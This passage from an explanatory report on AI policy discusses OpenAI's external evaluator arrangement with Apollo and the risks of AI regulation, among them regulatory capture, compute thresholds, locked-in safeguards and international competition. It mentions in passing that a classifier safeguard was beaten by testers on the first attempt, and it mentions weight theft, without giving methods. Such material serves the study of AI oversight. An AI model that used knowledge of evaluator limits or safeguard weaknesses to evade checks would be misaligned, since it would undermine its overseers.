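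Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that researchers have complained about these limits. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, and Apollo must involve the company before talking substantively with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

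Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's promise. Under the Apollo terms he quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so publicly.

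That last right is valuable because a refusal is itself a warning. But evaluators can't stop a release themselves. A customer, a court or a government has to act on their findings, and only governments can act quickly enough to stop it in time.

### How rules could backfire

Large companies can use regulation to keep out small ones. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that AI companies may use safety concerns to win rules that protect them from competition. Legal bills that Google could easily afford could ruin a start-up. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, says that conflicting state laws are especially costly for smaller businesses.

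Legislators have mostly dealt with this by exempting small developers. The FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which is very expensive. The rejected Utah bill kept its heaviest duties for companies earning at least $500 million a year. But as training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model may fall below a fixed computing threshold.

Rules can also lock in a poor safeguard. If a law passed in January 2025 had required the classifiers Anthropic was then testing, developers might still be running a system that cost almost 30 times as much as its successor and missed more attacks. Winter and Bullock want governments to build the capacity to regulate before using it, but they support reporting duties and whistleblower protections immediately because these cost companies little and help governments learn what to require.

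A law can require a result instead of a particular technique, such as how long a safeguard must withstand expert attackers. Regulators would then need people who can test for that result. They would also have to keep updating the test, as AISI found when Zero Energy was beaten on the first attempt.

The last danger is that careful countries slow their own developers and lose the lead to careless countries. This depends partly on whom the rules cover. The EU's duties apply to any company that sells a covered model there, wherever it is based, so a foreign developer gains nothing by being careless unless it gives up that market. China also has compulsory security assessments before public release, which Zhang and colleagues describe, although these deal mainly with content and ordinary security rather than catastrophic risks.

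Models that people can download are harder to control, because a user can run a copy that no regulator approved. A rule that delayed every closed model by a month would also use up a sixth to a quarter of their estimated four-to-six-month lead over downloadable models. But if developers spent that month protecting their model weights, the delay could preserve the lead, since a thief who copied the weights would close the gap at once.
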